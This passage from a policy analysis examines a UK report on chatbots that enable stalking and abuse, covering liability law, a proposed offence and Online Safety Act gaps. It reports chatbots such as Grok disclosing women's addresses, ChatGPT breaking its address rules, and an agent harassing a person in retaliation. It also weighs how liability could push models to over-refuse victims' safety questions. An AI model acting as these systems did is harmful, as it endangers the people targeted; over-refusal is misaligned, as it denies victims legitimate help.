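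McGlynn and colleagues blame this shortage on "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers fail to recognise violence against women as a harm. Their search terms may explain part of the shortage. The terms included "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and stalking, but not "language model", doxxing, privacy or surveillance, the words that computer scientists who study profiling and deanonymization tend to use. The search also ended in January 2026, before the deanonymization experiments and the Barcelona audit came out.

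The researchers also interviewed 15 people from victims' organisations, technology companies, law and regulation, and read the documents developers publish about their models. They interviewed no victims, because they could not do so safely in five months. The report is therefore more useful on rules and law than on how often chatbots contribute to abuse.

### Where help with stalking falls

The report sorts abuse into four categories by the chatbot's role.

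| Category | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driven | Starts the abuse without a request | A companion chatbot sends its user unwanted sexual messages |
| Enabled | Gives a user advice, material or encouragement | An assistant helps a man follow his former partner |
| Simulated | Acts out abuse with the user | A character plays a part in a rape scenario |
| Normalising | Excuses or trivialises abuse | A chatbot agrees with a myth about rape |

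Help with stalking belongs under "enabled". McGlynn and colleagues also put Florence's bots there, although the bots talked to strangers. They would count an agent that harasses someone in retaliation, as Shambaugh's did, as "driven". They accept that the categories overlap. For example, an excuse for tracking a wife, like those in the Barcelona audit, normalises abuse when a man reads it and also helps him commit abuse when he sends it to her.

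If a chatbot helps a stalker, there is a human offender, and the legal question is whether the company shares his guilt. But if an agent starts the abuse unprompted, there may be nobody who intended it.

The report calls chatbot-enabled abuse "markedly more dangerous" than earlier abuse through technology, because chatbots give personal advice along with encouragement. Its evidence is mainly Futurism's tests of Grok, Refuge's tests and a few criminal cases. These show that chatbots have given such help, but not that stalkers who get it do more harm than those who don't.

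### Rules for users and rules for the model

McGlynn and colleagues found that developers often had rules for users, which let a company ban people who misuse its product, but no matching rules to shape what the model generates.

xAI was the clearest example. In March 2026 its policy banned stalking and doxxing, as it still does, and its terms made users responsible for whatever Grok generated. But the instructions for Grok itself told it to refuse only when a user showed "clear intent" to do something on a list of prohibited activities, and otherwise to assume good intent. Stalkers rarely make their intent that clear.

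xAI's published safety tests covered weapons, self-harm and child abuse, with no sign of a test for stalking. The company may have run tests that it didn't publish, but Grok's answers to Futurism suggest that they would have had little effect. X's stricter content rules also applied only when people used Grok through X. In Grok's own app, where nobody else could see the answer, the rules were looser.

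OpenAI publishes rules for users, which Doe's lawyers cited, and the Model Spec, a long set of rules for the model, some of which users can override. McGlynn and colleagues point out that the rule against gratuitously abusing individuals has an exception for users who explicitly ask for it. They wonder whether role-play could trigger the exception, but didn't test this. They give less attention to the model's rules on home addresses, which ChatGPT didn't follow in Novak's test. The gap was narrower at OpenAI than at xAI because OpenAI at least had such rules.

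Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans tracking a person's location or communications without consent. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 bans tracking or monitoring people without consent. These rules for users describe the banned conduct, which is clearer than a ban on "stalking" because a husband who checks his wife's location every hour may not think of himself as a stalker.

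The report recommends that developers test models for help with stalking and doxxing and publish refusal rates. Anthropic comes closest, publishing separate test results for tracking and surveillance, but it doesn't report a refusal rate for stalking.

### What the Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and should be in full effect by mid-2027, according to *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a parliamentary briefing. The Act requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers chatbots only in part. According to *AI chatbots and online regulation*, by the regulator Ofcom, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't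 generate pornography.

| Service or content | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A site where users publish characters for others to talk to | Probably covered |
| Grok's posts on X | Covered |
| Search results within a chatbot's answer | Covered |
| Text that comes from the model itself | Often not covered |
| A companion app with no search, sharing or pornography | Not covered |

The Act can therefore cover only part of a product. If a man asks an assistant about his former partner, the Act may cover a web page the assistant retrieves but not the plan it writes for meeting her outside work. Even where the Act applies, its main duties for adults' safety concern illegal content, and an accurate address or a friendly birthday note is usually legal in itself.

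The limits have already affected the investigation into X that Ofcom opened in 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok. Ofcom couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

### The need to prove intent

A stalker who uses a chatbot commits the same offence as one who doesn't, but it is much harder to convict the company that developed the chatbot. As McGlynn and colleagues describe the law in March 2026, an accessory to a crime must intend to assist or encourage it and must know its essential elements, though prosecutors don't have to show that the stalker would have stopped without the help. To convict a company, they must find one person with the guilty state of mind who is senior enough to count as its "directing mind and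 will", which is rarely possible in a large company.

The researchers suggest that a prosecution might succeed if executives learned that many people were using their chatbot to plan stalking and did nothing. A court can treat a result as intended if the defendant foresaw it as virtually certain, so it might find that the executives intended to help. No English court has yet applied this reasoning to a chatbot.

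Civil law is less demanding in some respects, because the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers people who ought to have known that their conduct amounted to harassment. The Court of Appeal used it to hold that British Gas could be liable for threatening letters that its computer system kept sending to a former customer. But British Gas sent those letters itself. When a stalker sends messages that an assistant drafted for him, the victim would probably have to show that the company behind the assistant meant to bring about his conduct and knew that the conduct was wrongful.

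Negligence requires no intent, but English courts haven't decided whether a chatbot company owes any duty of care to people its users target. A company might compare itself to a knife manufacturer, which isn't liable for a stabbing. McGlynn and colleagues prefer to compare it to a man who left horses unattended in a busy street and was liable for the damage. That comparison becomes stronger once someone has warned the company about a particular user, as Doe says she warned OpenAI.

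Product liability doesn't fill the gap either, because Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears to cover only physical products. The EU, by contrast, has extended its product liability rules to software.

### The proposed offence

McGlynn and colleagues want to avoid the question of intent by punishing companies for creating a danger, as the law already does with dangerous driving. Their draft offence works as follows:

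- A person or company deploys a chatbot, which means creating it, supplying it or making it available in some other way.
- The deployment is dangerous, meaning there is a substantial risk that the chatbot will generate certain kinds of content. These include content that seriously harms a user, unlawful sexual images, simulated rape and content that helps a user commit a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act.
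- The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to reduce the risk. A court could consider testing, a gradual release, enforcement of the company's rules and what the company did after release.
- The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine or both.

The part about priority offences matters most for stalking, because stalking and harassment are both on the Act's list and this part protects people who have never used the chatbot. The part about serious harm covers only users.

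The draft also lets "the person who is or may be the victim of the content" sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction. A woman in Doe's position could therefore go to court before the harm was complete, without first persuading prosecutors to act.

### An AI safety act and a commission for complaints

The report's other main proposal is an AI safety act. Developers would have to assess the risks of their products before release, with a specific assessment of violence against women. They would also have to publish the results, put safeguards in place and act quickly on problems, if necessary by withdrawing the service until they had fixed them. A new research institute would test products for harms to women and marginalised groups.

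The proposed act would require a way for "any user of the product" to report incidents. Taken literally, this wording excludes stalking victims who have never opened an account. Parliament could fix this by changing "any user of the product" to "any person".

Victims also need somewhere to go when a company ignores them. Ofcom can fine companies but doesn't investigate individual complaints. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, makes the same criticism about children harmed by chatbots. The report proposes an Online Safety Commission, partly modelled on Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who can have serious online abuse removed. The commission could take complaints and order compensation. For private chats, it would also need powers to make a company preserve records and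 restrict a user, but the proposal doesn't spell these out.

The researchers want a general right to sue AI companies that breach their legal duties. California already gives people harmed by companion chatbots a right to sue. The report also argues that, because victims can't see how a model works, the company should have to disprove negligence once a claimant has met a lower standard of proof.

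### The case against the proposals

"Substantial risk" is a vague standard for a product with millions of users. If a chatbot gives harmful help in a share q of its conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q, the chance that a single conversation gives harmful help, is one in a million. A service with 10 million conversations a day would almost certainly give harmful help every day. One with 1,000 a day would have a 0.1% chance of doing so on any given day and about a 31% chance over a year. The draft doesn't specify whether the risk is measured over a day, a year or a single conversation. If it means a day or a year, every large chatbot counts as dangerous, and the case depends entirely on whether the company took reasonable steps.

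The draft is also unclear about who must prove those steps. According to the report, a company would only have to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and prosecutors would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But the draft requires the accused "to prove" it. English courts often take those words to mean that the accused must show the defence is more likely true than not, though they can read them more narrowly to keep a trial fair. Parliament would have to settle this because the offence carries five years in prison.

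The draft's incentives are a bigger problem for victims. An executive could go to prison if the company's chatbot helps a stalker, but would face no penalty if it refused to tell a woman how to check her car for a tracker. Lawyers would advise the company to make the chatbot refuse both requests. The draft could reduce this pressure by listing good service to victims among the reasonable steps, which would require a company to publish its refusal rates for both legitimate and harmful questions.

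Critics make a similar complaint about the existing Act. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), by a blogger on internet law, lists their objections, including unclear scope, excessive removal of users' posts and a chilling effect on small, low-risk forums. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would make an already prescriptive law more complex.

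Small developers would find testing and legal advice harder to afford. But an exemption based on size could also exempt small character platforms, where an abuser can do a lot of harm with one persona. A better exemption would depend on what a product can do. For example, a chatbot that only answers questions about a shop's opening hours has little need for a stalking assessment.

Open-weight developers can't repair or recall copies of a model that strangers have downloaded. This is a difficulty under the draft because deployment continues for as long as a chatbot is available, and the defence takes account of repairs after release. The draft covers systems with a conversational interface, so the person who turns a downloaded model into a chatbot might be responsible instead of the model's developer. Prosecutors could pursue a company that does this, but would struggle to find a stalker running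 a chatbot at home.

Another objection is that existing law already punishes stalkers, as the Florence and Dadig convictions show. AI companies also tend to blame misuse by users. Yvonne McDermott Rees, who co-wrote the report, replies in Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls* that the abuse results from how companies build and govern chatbots. Her main example is companion chatbots that send sexual messages to their own users, which isn't evidence about stalking. Futurism's tests are better evidence for her argument, because Grok gave out addresses when other assistants declined similar requests. The companies' choices affected the responses, although the user was responsible for each request.

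Those choices justify duties for companies more clearly than they justify prison sentences. A duty to test for stalking, publish the results and answer victims' reports would address most of the failures described in earlier sections. It would also put less pressure on companies to make their models refuse everything than prison sentences would.

### What the government and Parliament have done

Early in 2026, after the outcry over Grok's sexualised images, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content, DW reported. Ministers then proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let them extend the Act by regulation. Kidron wanted a criminal offence for unsafe chatbots, and 31 organisations and individuals supported her, according to MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026).

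On 18 March the House of Lords voted for such an offence, but the government still preferred regulation, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The Lords' version required the chatbot to have produced prohibited content, whereas McGlynn and colleagues, whose report came out the following week, would punish the risk of producing it.

The bill became law on 29 April. It requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a notice, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) highlights new AI offences, which cover tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These offences are narrower than the one the Lords approved.

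On 8 December the government began a seven-week consultation on using its new power. It is seeking views on how to close the gap, not whether to, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). Ministers propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The consultation also covers tools that act on a user's behalf, so the rules could cover an agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh. Companies that break the rules could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

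It isn't clear how much this will help stalking victims. The amendment ministers proposed in March covered the use of AI to commit or facilitate priority offences, which would include stalking. But the harms the government named in December were child abuse material, intimate images, fraud, terrorism, suicide and self-harm. If the regulations deal only with illegal content, they may not cover an assistant that finds a woman's new address, since the answer is harmful only because of who receives it. Parliament will have little chance to correct this, because members can accept or reject such regulations but can't amend them.

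The Act's record so far is another reason for caution. At a hearing in November, the chair of the House of Lords committee reviewing it said that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Ministers are also seeking power, through a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to inspect AI companies and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament approves the clause, the government could check whether an assistant helps stalkers, without relying on what the developer chooses to publish.

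### The EU directive on cyberstalking

Directive 2024/1385, the EU's law on violence against women and domestic violence, focuses on the stalker. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to write it into national law. They must make it a crime to use digital technology to keep someone under repeated or continuous surveillance, without consent or legal authority, to track or monitor their movements and activities. The surveillance must be likely to cause the person serious harm. The UK, which left the EU in 2020, doesn't have to follow the directive.

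A single request for an address wouldn't meet this definition, but a man who had a search agent check his former partner's movements every day might well meet it, even if he never contacted her. Because the test is whether serious harm is likely, prosecutors should not have to show that she knew about the surveillance or was already afraid.

The directive covers doxxing under a separate offence of cyber harassment, which includes publishing someone's personal data to incite others to harm them. States must also punish anyone who aids and abets cyberstalking, which could in principle include a chatbot company. But national rules on intent would still apply, so prosecutors might face much the same difficulty as in England.
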